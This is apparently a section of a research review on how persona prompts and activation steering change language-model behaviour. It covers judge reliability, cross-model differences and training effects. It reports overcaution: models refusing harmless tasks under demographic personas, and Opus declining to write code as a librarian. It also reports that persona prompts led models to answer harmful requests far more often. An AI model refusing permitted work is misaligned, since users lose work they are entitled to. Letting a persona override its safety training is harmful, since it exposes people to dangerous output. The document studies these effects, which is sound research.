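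In Llama-3.3 70B, the largest of the five models, entropy averaged 0.07 for mood and 0.40 for politics. Across all five, the personas were most consistent in surveys, essays and social media posts. In chat, the models were not significantly more consistent on the characteristics in the prompt than on characteristics it didn't mention. This is partly because a question about music gives a model little chance to express political views. A pair of political prompts could therefore have a large separation on a survey and almost none in ordinary conversation, so the researcher should measure the separation on the kind of task that the training will use.

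Consistency can also decline during a conversation. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had the models chat for 18 turns with a neutral partner. Between turns 6 and 18, the judges' score for the high-ADHD persona fell by 3.5 points, while the models' own questionnaire score rose by 0.2. Reusens and colleagues found that a follow-up turn slightly improved consistency, but the model replied only twice in each of their conversations. A persona may become clearer as the model says more and then weaken as the prompt gets further away.

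### How far to trust the judge

All these measurements depend on the judge, which makes mistakes. Suppose it recognises the trait in a share $a$ of the answers that show it, and wrongly reports it in a share $f$ of those that don't. The measured rate under the positive prompt is then $ap + f(1-p)$, and under the negative prompt it is $aq + f(1-q)$. Subtracting gives

$$(a - f)(p - q).$$

If $a$ is 0.85 and $f$ is 0.10, a true separation of 0.80 appears as 0.60. This kind of error makes every pair look less separated than it is, but never creates a separation where none exists.

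The measured separation is only accurate if the judge makes the same errors on both sets of answers. If neither set shows the trait, but the judge wrongly reports it in 30% of the positive answers and 5% of the negative ones, the measured separation is 0.25 when the true separation is zero. Differences in length could cause this. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared ratings by 151 people with those of three judges. The judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, and the people's at 0.44. The trait included unrequested caveats and preambles as well as length, so the judges seem to have relied more on length than people did.

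Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing its scores with people's, and the results vary widely. Feng and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.91 with three experts on 200 answers. In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026), two people's scores correlated at about 0.95 with each other but only 0.79 with the judge's. Contreras found an average correlation of 0.51 between people and judges, ranging from 0.25 for deference to 0.63 for guardedness.

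Much of this variation probably comes from how different the answers were. Feng and colleagues chose answers that covered the full range of trait expression. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* checked its judge on pairs with one answer scored below 20 and the other above 70, where a mistake is least likely. Contreras compared the ordinary behaviour of 25 models, which presumably differs less. High agreement on extreme answers is good reason to trust the scores of 90 and 10 for model A, but much less reason to trust the difference between 92 and 85 for model C. The validation sample also needs answers from the middle of the scale and pairs with similar scores.

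Using several judges reduces random error but not a bias that they share. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) compared how language models and people judged subjective qualities such as clarity and persona consistency. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Pairs of language models averaged 0.51, while pairs of a person and a language model averaged 0.01. The three judges in the ADHD study also agreed closely, but Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues still checked their accuracy by having five psychologists score 20 of the texts. They found agreement of 0.95, although with so few texts the confidence interval ran from 0.57 to 0.99.

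A judge may also score its own answers differently from those of other models. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) notes that a judge may choose its own wrong answer because the question is hard, so it counts as bias only the extra preference for that answer over an equally poor one from another model. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compared answers of equal quality and found that more capable models were often no less biased, and sometimes more so. Both studies concern preferences between answers, not trait scores. If a judge added five points to the scores of all its own answers, the separation would stay the same, but if it overlooked sycophancy only in its own flattering answers, the separation would shrink and the model would look harder to prompt than it is.

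Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, used gpt-oss-20b to score its own answers and those of another model. To validate this judge, they had gpt-oss-20b and GPT-4.1-mini score a third model's answers on three traits, and their scores showed similar trends. This supports using gpt-oss-20b to judge other models, but it can't show how gpt-oss-20b scores its own answers. Contreras avoided this problem by having no judge rate a model from its own developer. That is safer than excluding only the judge's own answers, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges also favoured related models.

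## How the same persona prompt works in different models

A pair of prompts can separate two behaviours well in one model but fail in another because the other model already shows the trait by default, refuses the persona, or plays a cruder character than the prompt describes. Researchers have found all three problems by giving the same personas to more than one model.

### Which traits a model already has

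Zeng and colleagues audited 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Seventeen describe how a clinician might talk to a patient, eight how a teacher might talk to a young child, and nine how an AI agent might approach a task. The other 19 are general traits such as sycophancy, sarcasm and the Big Five. For each trait, they computed a persona vector from the answers to opposed prompts, then used activation steering, which adds a multiple of that vector to the model's activations as it generates text.

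The researchers label each trait using two numbers. The default score $B$ is the judge's average score, from 0 to 100, for answers without steering. The gain $G$ is the average rise in that score, across the layers they tried, when they add 2.5 times the vector.

| Label | Default score $B$ | Gain $G$ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 70 or more | 10 or less | The model already shows the trait |
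| Steerable | Below 70 | 10 or more, with scores tending to rise as steering gets stronger | The model doesn't show much of the trait, but steering can add it |
| Intractable | Below 70 | 10 or less, or no usable answers to compute a vector from | The model doesn't show much of the trait, and this method can't add it |

Optimism in gpt-oss-20b had a default score of 76.0 and a gain of 10.3, which fits none of the labels' definitions. Zeng and colleagues counted it as steerable.

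The next table gives the number of steerable, natural and intractable traits, in that order.

| Group of traits | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| General (19) | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
| Clinician (17) | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| Teacher (8) | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agent (9) | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

The two models are nearly identical outside the general group, and even have the same six natural clinician traits, including empathy and trustworthiness. Steering can add most general traits to Qwen3-8B, whereas gpt-oss-20b more often already has the trait or resists it. The average gain for these traits was 21.4 points in Qwen3-8B and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b.

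The positive prompt can raise the score for a natural trait by at most 30 points. So to get a strong contrast for "resourceful", for example, a researcher would have to make either model much less resourceful than usual.

The results for gpt-oss-20b cover only 18 general traits because "evil" is missing. The model refused to write positive examples when the system prompt contained the word "evil", so the positive set was empty and no vector could be computed. A related fine-tuned model did produce the contrast. An empty set gives no measurement, which is different from a separation of zero. An average separation over the remaining traits leaves out the trait that the model resisted most.

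Some of the labels may also reflect the test questions. Zeng and colleagues list humour among the most natural traits of gpt-oss-20b, and steering the model towards humour lowered its humour score by 27 points. But their sample question for this trait is "Tell me a joke", and a model that follows that instruction would score highly even if it isn't usually humorous.

A low gain is ambiguous too. A model that barely reacts to the prompts will tend to have a short vector, and 2.5 times a short vector is still a small intervention, so weak prompts could make a trait look intractable. Moving the cut-off for the gain to 5 or 15 also changes the labels of up to ten traits per model, but Qwen3-8B had more steerable general traits than gpt-oss-20b at every cut-off.

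Zeng and colleagues warn against reading too much into that difference. The two models differ in family, size and post-training, so the audit can't show which of these caused the difference. The researchers treat the patterns that both models share as the firmer result.

### A cheap way to check before writing prompts

The full test takes about 13 hours on a single GPU for each trait. Zeng and colleagues propose a quick screen that uses only the default score, measured on 20 to 40 questions. It labels a trait natural if the score is at least 70, intractable if the model refuses to write positive examples, and steerable otherwise. The screen agreed with the full test on 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B (92.5%) and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b (88.5%). Giving every trait the most common label would have matched the full test on 53% and 56% of traits, respectively.

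Some of this agreement is built in, because the default score is also part of the definition of each label. In nine of the ten disagreements, the screen labeled a trait steerable and the full test labeled it natural. This is harder to explain, because a natural trait must have a default score of at least 70, and with that score the screen would have labeled it natural too. Presumably the two default scores came from different sets of answers.

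The screen is still a sensible first step if the researcher treats it as a check on the default persona. It can't predict the result of the full test, which measures steering, or how far a prompt moves the model.

### Do rankings carry over from one model to another?

*Persona Non Grata* gives a reason to study prompting and steering separately. It covers 25 personas built from the Big Five personality traits, including narcissistic and psychopathic ones, in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B and two sizes of Qwen3.5. The researchers measured how often each persona led a model to give an unsafe answer to a harmful request, then ranked the personas by that rate.

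When personas came from a system prompt, their safety rankings were similar in all four models, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.96 for each pair of models. With activation steering, the rankings differed between models, and the rankings from prompting didn't predict them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of unsafe answers under steering ranged from 8.7% to 81.8% depending on the persona. The least safe persona was a conscientious and agreeable one, which was among the safest with a system prompt. In Qwen3.5-27B, the rate under steering ranged from 1.5% to 5.2%, so the choice of persona made little difference.

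A label such as "steerable" or "intractable" is therefore a poor guide to what a prompt will do. But the prompting results suggest that a researcher can learn from one model which personas are likely to have the strongest effect in another.

But a ranking of 25 personas gives little information about the distance between any two of them, and an opposed pair depends on that distance. The order of two personas can even change from one model to another. In Llama-3.1-8B, a persona low in conscientiousness produced unsafe answers 41.4% of the time and the psychopathic persona 27.6%. In Gemma-3-27B, the rates were 42.0% and 53.3%. Personas from opposite ends of the ranking are less likely to swap places, but the gap between them still has to be measured in each model.

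### A librarian who is asked to write code

Most persona prompts specify how the model should behave. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a prompt mainly describes a person. They gave 12 programming tasks with automated tests to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then the flagship models of Anthropic and OpenAI.

The system prompt was either neutral or one of three biographies, each several paragraphs long. Maya is an engineer who likes well-structured code, and Ron is a start-up engineer who likes to keep things simple. Linnea is a research librarian whose biography doesn't mention code. The researchers included hers as a control, to check that a long biography without any engineering in it made no difference. Each model attempted each task five times under each of the four prompts, which gave 480 answers.

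The table shows how much longer or shorter the visible answer was than with the neutral prompt, and the average share of tests that the code passed.

| System prompt | Opus 4.8: length | Opus 4.8: tests passed | GPT-5.5: length | GPT-5.5: tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.92 | – | 0.97 |
| Maya | +16% | 0.87 | −3% | 0.96 |
| Ron | −30% | 0.90 | −25% | 0.96 |
| Linnea | −20% | 0.67 | −9% | 0.95 |

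The control had the largest effect on correctness. As Linnea, Opus included a disclaimer, such as "I'm a research librarian, not a software developer", in 55 of its 60 answers. It wrote no code in 12 answers. All 59 of GPT-5.5's usable answers contained code, and none included a disclaimer.

The 12 answers without code came from only three tasks, all of which asked for a new program. Opus declined every time on two of them. When the task was to repair or reorganise existing code, Opus always supplied code, usually with a disclaimer.

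An answer without code scores zero, so these 12 answers explain most of the fall from 0.92 to 0.67. The other 48 averaged about 0.84. Of those, the answers with a disclaimer averaged about 0.83 and the five without one averaged 0.87, so the disclaimers themselves seem to have lowered scores only slightly.

Salomon and colleagues pre-registered the study, meaning that they fixed their hypotheses and tests before collecting the data. Only some of the results have that protection:

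| Result | Status |
|---|---|
| The effect of the persona on answer length, in tokens, differs between the models | Pre-registered and supported |
| Linnea gives the same results as the neutral prompt | Pre-registered; rejected for Opus, inconclusive for GPT-5.5 |
| The effect of the persona on correctness differs between the models | Significant in the pre-registered analysis, but only as a secondary measure |
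| Answer length in visible characters | Post hoc choice of main measure |
| Counts of disclaimers and of answers without code | Post hoc |

The researchers wrote the rules for counting disclaimers after noticing them in the answers. They had made correctness a secondary measure before the main run because both models passed nearly every test in a pilot. With scores that high, the study also couldn't have detected a persona that improved the code.

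The difference in correctness between the models was no longer significant ($p = 0.116$) in an exploratory reanalysis that allowed for answers to the same task being related. This is unsurprising because so much of the effect comes from three tasks. The result for length in tokens remained significant in the same reanalysis, but only narrowly.

Both models wrote shorter answers as Ron, possibly because his biography says that his code is usually shorter than his teammates'. Linnea's biography contains no such cue, and only Opus changed what it was willing to do as Linnea. A prompt that names the behaviour may therefore work more consistently across models than one that names an identity and leaves the model to infer the behaviour. This is a guess based on one librarian persona and two models, but it would be easy to test by adding or removing a single sentence.

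If a researcher used "You are a software engineer" and "You are a librarian" as opposed prompts for programming skill, they would probably find a large gap in correctness in Opus and almost none in GPT-5.5. The gap in Opus would mostly measure willingness to write code, because Opus can still program with the librarian prompt.

### Heroes, egoists and villains

Many opposed pairs set a good character against a bad one. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models play both equally well. It used 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, from paragons such as Jean Valjean to villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. The prompt told the model it was an expert actor and described the character and the scene, and the model wrote what followed. Language models then looked for places where the writing didn't fit the character.

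Average fidelity was 3.21 for the moral paragons, 3.14 for characters who were flawed but good, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the decline was between the flawed but good characters and the egoists. Changing the prompt from the second person to a more detached wording hardly affected the scores, and neither did turning on step-by-step reasoning in the seven models that offered it.

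The size of the decline depended on the model. Between flawed characters and egoists, the score fell by 0.65 for Qwen3-Max, 0.56 for Grok 4 and 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 0.30 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.24 for DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning. For villains alone, the 18 leaderboard entries ranged from 2.96 (GLM-4.6) to 2.33 (Qwen3-Max), a difference of 0.63, which is slightly larger than the average gap between paragons and villains.

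A model's general ability was a poor predictor of how well it played villains. Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning shared first place on Arena, a public ranking of chat models, but ranked fourteenth at playing villains. Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training and point to the low rankings of the Claude models, although DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max did worse than any of them.

One of their examples shows a villain played poorly. In a scene from a fantasy novel, the scheming queen Maeve tries to talk her way into the tower of Erawan, a suspicious king. GLM-4.6 wrote a tense exchange full of hints and calculated smiles. Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning wrote a shouting match in which Maeve insults the king and he threatens and shoves her. The judge deducted 8 points from GLM-4.6 and 16 from Claude.

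Yi and colleagues say that models often replace manipulation with crude aggression like this. They base this on their reading of the outputs and this one published comparison rather than a count. Their figures for individual traits only partly fit the claim. Negative traits lost more points on average than positive ones (3.41 against 3.16), but villains described as manipulative lost 3.39, slightly less than the 3.43 lost by paragons described as loyal.

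Crude aggression could mislead a researcher who measures only separation. A judge scoring the answers for hostility would rate the aggressive ones highly, so the pair of prompts would look successful. But if the researcher wanted to study manipulation, the positive answers would contain very little of it.

The scoring formula is another reason for caution. A character's score is

$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T,$$

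where $D$ is the total of the judge's deductions, $D_m$ is the largest single deduction and $T$ is the number of times the character speaks. Yi and colleagues added the last term because a longer dialogue offers more chances to make a mistake. But it also rewards length directly. The average gap between paragons and villains is 0.59, which a character can earn by speaking four more times. If models give villains fewer lines, part of the decline could come from the bonus. The formula also relies on a language model to spot the mistakes, and that judge may find a subtle schemer harder to assess than a brave hero.

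The study has no default condition, so it can't show how far each prompt moved a model. It does suggest that when a good persona is paired with a bad one, models will often give a weaker performance of the bad one, and that how much weaker varies between models.

A model can also make a character cruder by adding a stereotype. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models the answers to a personality questionnaire and asked each to describe the person behind them. They then changed the answers to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait linked to hostility and disregard for convention. The share of people that GPT-4o described as non-binary rose from 29.2% to 88.8%, while in GPT-3.5 it rose only from 0.1% to 0.3%.

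### When a persona leads to refusals

In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) counted refusals in 16 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used 15 personas, each defined by gender, race, religion or disability. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, or rate how polite or how offensive a text is. These requests are all harmless, so the researchers counted every refusal as a false one.

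The average refusal rate was 1.37% for the logic task, 5.64% for politeness and 14.68% for offensiveness. For offensiveness, it ranged from 0% in Qwen2.5-32B to 87.36% in Llama2-13B. That makes Llama2-13B look extremely sensitive to personas, but the researchers also ran the task without any persona:

| Model | Refusals with a persona | Refusals without one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 87.4% | 75.0% | 12.4 points |
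| Llama3-8B | 23.5% | 9.4% | 14.1 points |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 17.3% | 0.0% | 17.3 points |
| Gemma2-9B | 13.2% | 0.0% | 13.2 points |

Llama2-13B refused most of these requests anyway. The persona had a larger effect in Qwen1.5-32B, even though its overall refusal rate was much lower.

The refusal rate fell from one Llama generation to the next, but rose from 0.2% in Gemma-7B to 13.2% in the newer Gemma2-9B. It also varied by persona. Averaged over models and tasks, it was 14.7% for a Black persona, 12.3% for a white one and 4.2% for an able-bodied one. If a researcher used two such personas as an opposed pair, their results could differ simply because the model refused one more often.

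In a statistical analysis of all the results, the choice of model had the most influence on refusals, followed by the task, the persona and the wording of the prompt. Wording ranked last overall, but it can matter much more for a particular model and task. Qwen1.5-32B refused to rate offensiveness 52% of the time when the prompt allowed a free answer. About a third of the prompts did so, and they account for practically all of the model's refusals on this task. The refusals disappeared when the prompt told the model to answer only with a label.

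The counting method may have inflated some of these rates. The researchers searched for answers that began with phrases such as "I cannot", but their list also includes "No" followed by a comma or full stop. In some prompts, they asked whether a certain kind of person would classify something in a certain way, and an ordinary answer to that can start with "No". No one checked the classifications by hand.

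These prompts also ask the model to predict a person's judgement, which is a different task from speaking as that person. All 16 models are several generations old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest, but the comparison with and without a persona would work just as well on a current model.

### Five ways to respond to a persona prompt

Refusals can have opposite causes. When gpt-oss-20b refused to write evil answers, the persona prompt had failed to replace the default persona. When Opus declined to write code as Linnea, the prompt had worked so well that the model stopped doing the task. An automatic count would not distinguish the two, so a researcher has to read some of the answers.

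The table lists the main kinds of response. A model can show several of them with one persona, as Opus did with Linnea, and respond differently to another.

| Response | What the answers look like | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Full enactment | The model speaks and acts as the character would | GLM-4.6 came close with Maeve and Erawan, in Yi and colleagues |
| Refusal | The model declines the persona or the task | gpt-oss-20b with "evil", in Zeng and colleagues; Qwen1.5-32B with demographic personas, in Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues; 12 of Opus 4.8's answers as a librarian, in Salomon and colleagues |
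| Disclaimer | The model says that it is the wrong person for the task, but often does it anyway | 55 of Opus 4.8's 60 answers as a librarian, in Salomon and colleagues |
| Caricature | The model exaggerates one feature or replaces a subtle trait with a cruder one | Claude Opus 4.1's shouting match, in Yi and colleagues |
| No change from default | The answers are much the same as without the persona | GPT-5.5 as a librarian, apart from slightly shorter answers, in Salomon and colleagues |

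## How training affects a model's readiness to take on a persona

If one model plays a villain and another refuses, it is presumably because their developers trained them differently. Comparing released models can't show which part of training is responsible, because the models differ in too many ways at once. Better evidence comes from experiments that train one model in several ways, and from open models whose developers publish checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved at different points in training).

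### What pretraining supplies

A model can only play a character that it has learned to write. To find out when a model learns to do this, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* tried to compute persona vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at each of 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B.

A model without chat training doesn't follow system prompts, so the researchers rewrote the prompts as descriptions of a man called Alex. In one positive prompt, Alex "operates with a chillingly clear intent: to cause harm". In the matching negative prompt, he has strong ethics and likes to help. The researchers also turned a question about what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet into an unfinished sentence for the model to continue: "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside".

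The first usable vectors appeared about 0.22% of the way through pretraining, but the traits developed at different speeds. The vector for evil reached its full steering effect by about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The researchers suggest that evil is common online and simple to write, whereas humour takes skill that the model is still acquiring. The traits may form earlier than the vectors show, because the method only works once the model writes fluently enough for a judge to score the text. In Apertus-8B, a second open model, the vectors existed at the earliest available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through.

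A model can have a direction for a trait without reliably showing the trait on request. The researchers recorded how often the continuations under a positive description scored at least 50 for the trait. This pass rate generally rose during pretraining, but some checkpoints with low pass rates produced vectors that steered as strongly as those from later checkpoints. The pass rate also depended on the kind of text. For evil, 72% of the generated pairs passed when the prompt described Alex, 28% when it was a story and 14% when it was a dialogue.

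The evidence that pretraining supplies these traits is therefore good, at least for two open models. But if two chat models both learned to write evil characters during pretraining, pretraining doesn't explain why one will play such a character and the other won't. It more plausibly explains differences in a trait like humour, which some models may never have learned well.

### How firmly post-training fixes the default persona

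Lu and colleagues tried to locate the default persona among the other characters a model can play. They used much the same procedure as for their 240 traits, but had the three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, including consultant, teacher, ghost and leviathan. A judge sorted the answers into full role-play, partial role-play (the model still identifies as an AI) and no role-play. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations separately for full and partial role-play, provided there were at least ten answers of that kind. This gave between 377 and 463 role vectors per model.

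Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, gave almost the same main direction in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters were at the other. The default persona was 3% of the range away from the consultants' end. On each of the next nine directions, it was at least 27% away from either end.

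Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as

$$a = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} v_r,$$

where $\bar{h}_{\text{default}}$ is the average activation for the default persona, $R$ is the set of fully played roles and $v_r$ is the vector for role $r$. Moving a model's activations against $a$ makes it less like the Assistant.

The researchers tested this on 50 roles that are already close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. The models normally play such roles while still saying they are AIs. When Qwen was asked where it came from while playing an economist, it said that Alibaba's Tongyi Lab had developed it. After the researchers pushed it away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Llama was the most likely to give up its AI identity, Gemma tended to take on non-human identities, and Qwen was the most likely to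 claim to be human.

Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" models to the default persona, partly because models can leave it without any persona prompt. In simulated conversations, all three models stayed near the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but moved away when the user discussed emotional problems or questioned the model about its own nature. Their position along the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message. With persona prompts designed to make them comply with harmful requests, the models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kind of request without a persona.

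This shows that the default persona is easy to dislodge in these three models, but not how much post-training helps keep it in place. Lu and colleagues didn't measure how easily the persona could be dislodged at successive stages of training, and they didn't test any frontier models. Because they filtered the answers, the map also doesn't show how often a model agrees to play a role.

Tests on base models suggest that post-training builds on structure the base model already has. When the base version of Gemma read the chat version's answers, its activations varied along nearly the same directions as the chat version's. Adding the Assistant Axis to the activations of base Gemma and Llama models also made them more likely to continue the phrase "My job is to" by describing themselves as therapists, consultants or similar professionals.

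A prompted character may also keep part of the Assistant. *Many Are My Names* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler features, to compare the default persona with role-play and with characters in stories. Features of the Assistant's traits and identity remained active during role-play but were absent when the model wrote a story character. If this holds generally, two opposed role-play prompts produce two versions of the Assistant, and a third-person story might give a stronger contrast. A researcher could test this by rewriting a pair of system prompts as third-person descriptions of a character such as Alex.

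### Training against particular traits

Developers also train models to avoid specific behaviour, such as cruelty or flattery. OLMo-3 is useful for studying such training because its post-training has three published stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) then rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

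*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* reports that SFT weakened the steering effect only for impoliteness, which fits the polite tone of the example answers. The effects for evil and sycophancy fell after DPO, and RLVR made little further difference. The researchers attribute the fall to preference pairs that mark harmful answers as worse. That is plausible, but they didn't retrain without those pairs, so another part of DPO could be responsible. The chat version of Apertus showed less suppression overall, except for evil, where vectors from most of pretraining had almost no effect.

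Clark also found that the score for steering OLMo-3-7B towards honesty fell after DPO. A higher score means steering works better. The model has two versions, Instruct for ordinary chat and Think for step-by-step reasoning.

| Version | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Think | 4.2 | 1.2 | 6.4 |

Clark hypothesizes that safety training adds filters that detect and block attempts to override the persona. The Instruct results fit this, but the Think version recovered completely in its last training stage. Clark describes all the effects as small.

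These two studies agree about DPO, but they used the same model family and both measured steering, which poorly predicts the effects of prompting. The final Think model has the highest score in the table, yet Clark's opposed prompts made no difference to its average score on moral dilemmas.

The evidence that safety training makes some personas unavailable through prompting is mostly indirect. For example, gpt-oss-20b refused to write evil answers, which is what we would expect if safety training had this effect. Conversely, whether a model refuses depends partly on its active persona, as Zhong and Li (2026) found in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*.

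### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

A program that checks maths answers gives a correct answer the same reward whether the model sounds like a professor or a small child. In *PerMix-RLVR*, Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026) argue that training on such rewards can still make a model less expressive, because some styles lead to more correct answers than others.

Their argument treats an answer as a style $s$ combined with a line of reasoning. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid x)$ be the original model's probability of using style $s$ on problem $x$, and $\mu(s,x)$ the probability that it solves the problem in that style. Let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. In theory, training changes the probability of each style to

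$$\pi^*(s \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid x)\left[1 + (e^{1/\beta} - 1)\,\mu(s,x)\right].$$

Suppose a model answers half the time in a childlike style, solving 20% of problems, and half the time in a textbook style, solving 80%. With $\beta = 0.5$, the term in brackets is about 2.3 for the childlike style and 6.1 for the textbook style. The childlike style therefore falls from 50% to 27% of answers, although nobody penalised it directly. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that style and reasoning are less separate in practice than this example assumes.

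The first comparison tested released models on MATH500, a set of competition-style maths problems, under 16 personas. The stability score is a model's accuracy with its worst persona divided by its accuracy with its best. It was 0.97 for Qwen3-32B, whose training included RLVR, and 0.71 for Llama-3.1-8B, whose training didn't. But Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.93 without RLVR, so size explains much of the gap. Qwen3-0.6B, which scored 0.88, is a fairer match for Llama-3.1-8B because both solved roughly 45% of the problems with most personas. That result fits the argument better, although Qwen3-0.6B learned from the outputs of larger Qwen models and had no RLVR of its own.

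Stability is useful to someone who wants correct answers, but it also makes opposed prompts less effective. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy was 72.2% with a "clever" persona and 67.5% with a "dumb" one, a difference of 4.7 points.

In a more informative controlled experiment, they trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in different ways on the same school maths problems. They then measured persona consistency with PersonaGym, a role-play test in which judges score how well a model keeps to its assigned identity.

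| Added training | Persona consistency | Stability on MATH500 | Average accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.19 | 0.619 | 42.5% |
| SFT on worked solutions | 2.53 | 0.805 | 34.6% |
| RLVR | 3.06 | 0.675 | 46.8% |
| PerMix-RLVR | 3.41 | 0.818 | 47.1% |

PerMix-RLVR, the proposed remedy, puts a randomly chosen persona in the system prompt for each training problem and otherwise leaves RLVR unchanged. None of the training personas appeared in the tests. Compared with ordinary RLVR, PerMix-RLVR improved persona consistency by 11.4% and stability by 21.2%. Accuracy with the worst persona rose from 34.0% to 41.0%.

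The harm from RLVR itself looks slight. Persona consistency fell by 0.13, about a fifth of the fall from SFT. All the consistency scores are multiples of 1/32, which would fit 16 personas with one whole-number rating from each of two judges. If that is how the researchers calculated them, the fall amounts to four rating points in total. The average over all five PersonaGym tasks rose from 2.76 to 2.79. The largest loss was in linguistic habits, which fell from 2.44 to 2.13, so RLVR may affect how a character speaks more than who it claims to be.

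The theory also only partly explains the remedy. The reward still doesn't depend on the persona, so the formula predicts that training will push every persona towards its most accurate style. That would make accuracy more stable, but it wouldn't raise persona consistency above the original model's 3.19. Training with many different system prompts might raise it, but the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the others.

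The OLMo-3 results also don't show that RLVR generally suppresses personas, since it made little difference in the pretraining study and Clark's Think model became easier to steer in its final stage. Of the causes considered here, training has the best-controlled experiment but one of the smallest measured effects.

### Training to obey the system prompt

A persona prompt is an instruction, so a model that has learned to obey its system prompt may take on any persona more readily. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* shows that a model can respond weakly to a persona prompt even when it is capable of playing the persona. The paper involves no training, so it doesn't directly test whether learning to obey system prompts has this effect.

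The method runs the same model twice for each token, once with the persona's system prompt and once with the default one. Each run produces logits, the raw scores that a softmax function converts into probabilities. The model then chooses the next token from

$$p_\alpha = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(z^{\text{sys}} + \alpha\,(z^{\text{sys}} - z^{\text{def}})\right),$$

where $z^{\text{sys}}$ and $z^{\text{def}}$ are the logits under the persona prompt and the default prompt. With $\alpha = 0$, this is ordinary prompting. A larger $\alpha$ exaggerates whatever the persona prompt changed.

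In one of the paper's examples, a model is told to play a six-year-old and give the melting point of iron. Suppose the next word can only be "1,538" or "really", as in "really hot". The logits here are invented.

| | Logit for "1,538" | Logit for "really" | Probability of "really" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 4 | 0 | 2% |
| Child prompt, $\alpha = 0$ | 2 | 1 | 27% |
| Child prompt, $\alpha = 1$ | 2 + (2 − 4) = 0 | 1 + (1 − 0) = 2 | 88% |

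The child prompt makes "really" far more likely, but "1,538" is still the most probable token. The researchers always chose the most probable token, so with ordinary prompting this model would give the exact temperature every time, and the persona prompt would seem to have had no effect. Doubling the prompt's effect is enough to change the answer.

In their maths test, they told five models to play one of two opposed personas, a strong student or a weak one, and measured accuracy on school maths problems. Each cell gives the strong student's accuracy minus the weak student's, in percentage points.

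| Model | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 91.0 − 88.0 = 3.0 | 89.5 − 46.5 = 43.0 | 83.0 − 30.0 = 53.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 92.5 − 91.0 = 1.5 | 90.0 − 31.5 = 58.5 | 75.5 − 11.0 = 64.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 95.0 − 94.5 = 0.5 | 96.5 − 44.5 = 52.0 | 83.0 − 21.5 = 61.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 − 43.0 = 40.5 | 75.5 − 12.5 = 63.0 | 65.5 − 12.5 = 53.0 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 89.0 − 19.0 = 70.0 | 88.0 − 13.0 = 75.0 | 81.5 − 10.5 = 71.0 |

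With ordinary prompting, the Qwen models barely distinguished the two students, while OLMo distinguished them clearly. At $\alpha = 1$, the Qwen models' weak students did much worse and their strong students scored about the same as before, so a general loss of ability can't explain the change. At $\alpha = 2$, the strong students also got worse, so some of the weak students' errors probably do come from a general loss of ability.

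The amplified difference comes entirely from the model's own logits, so the Qwen models were already responding to the weak-student prompt, but their default behaviour outweighed that response. This doesn't prove that post-training created the imbalance, since pretraining text also favours correct answers to maths problems and the researchers tested no base models.

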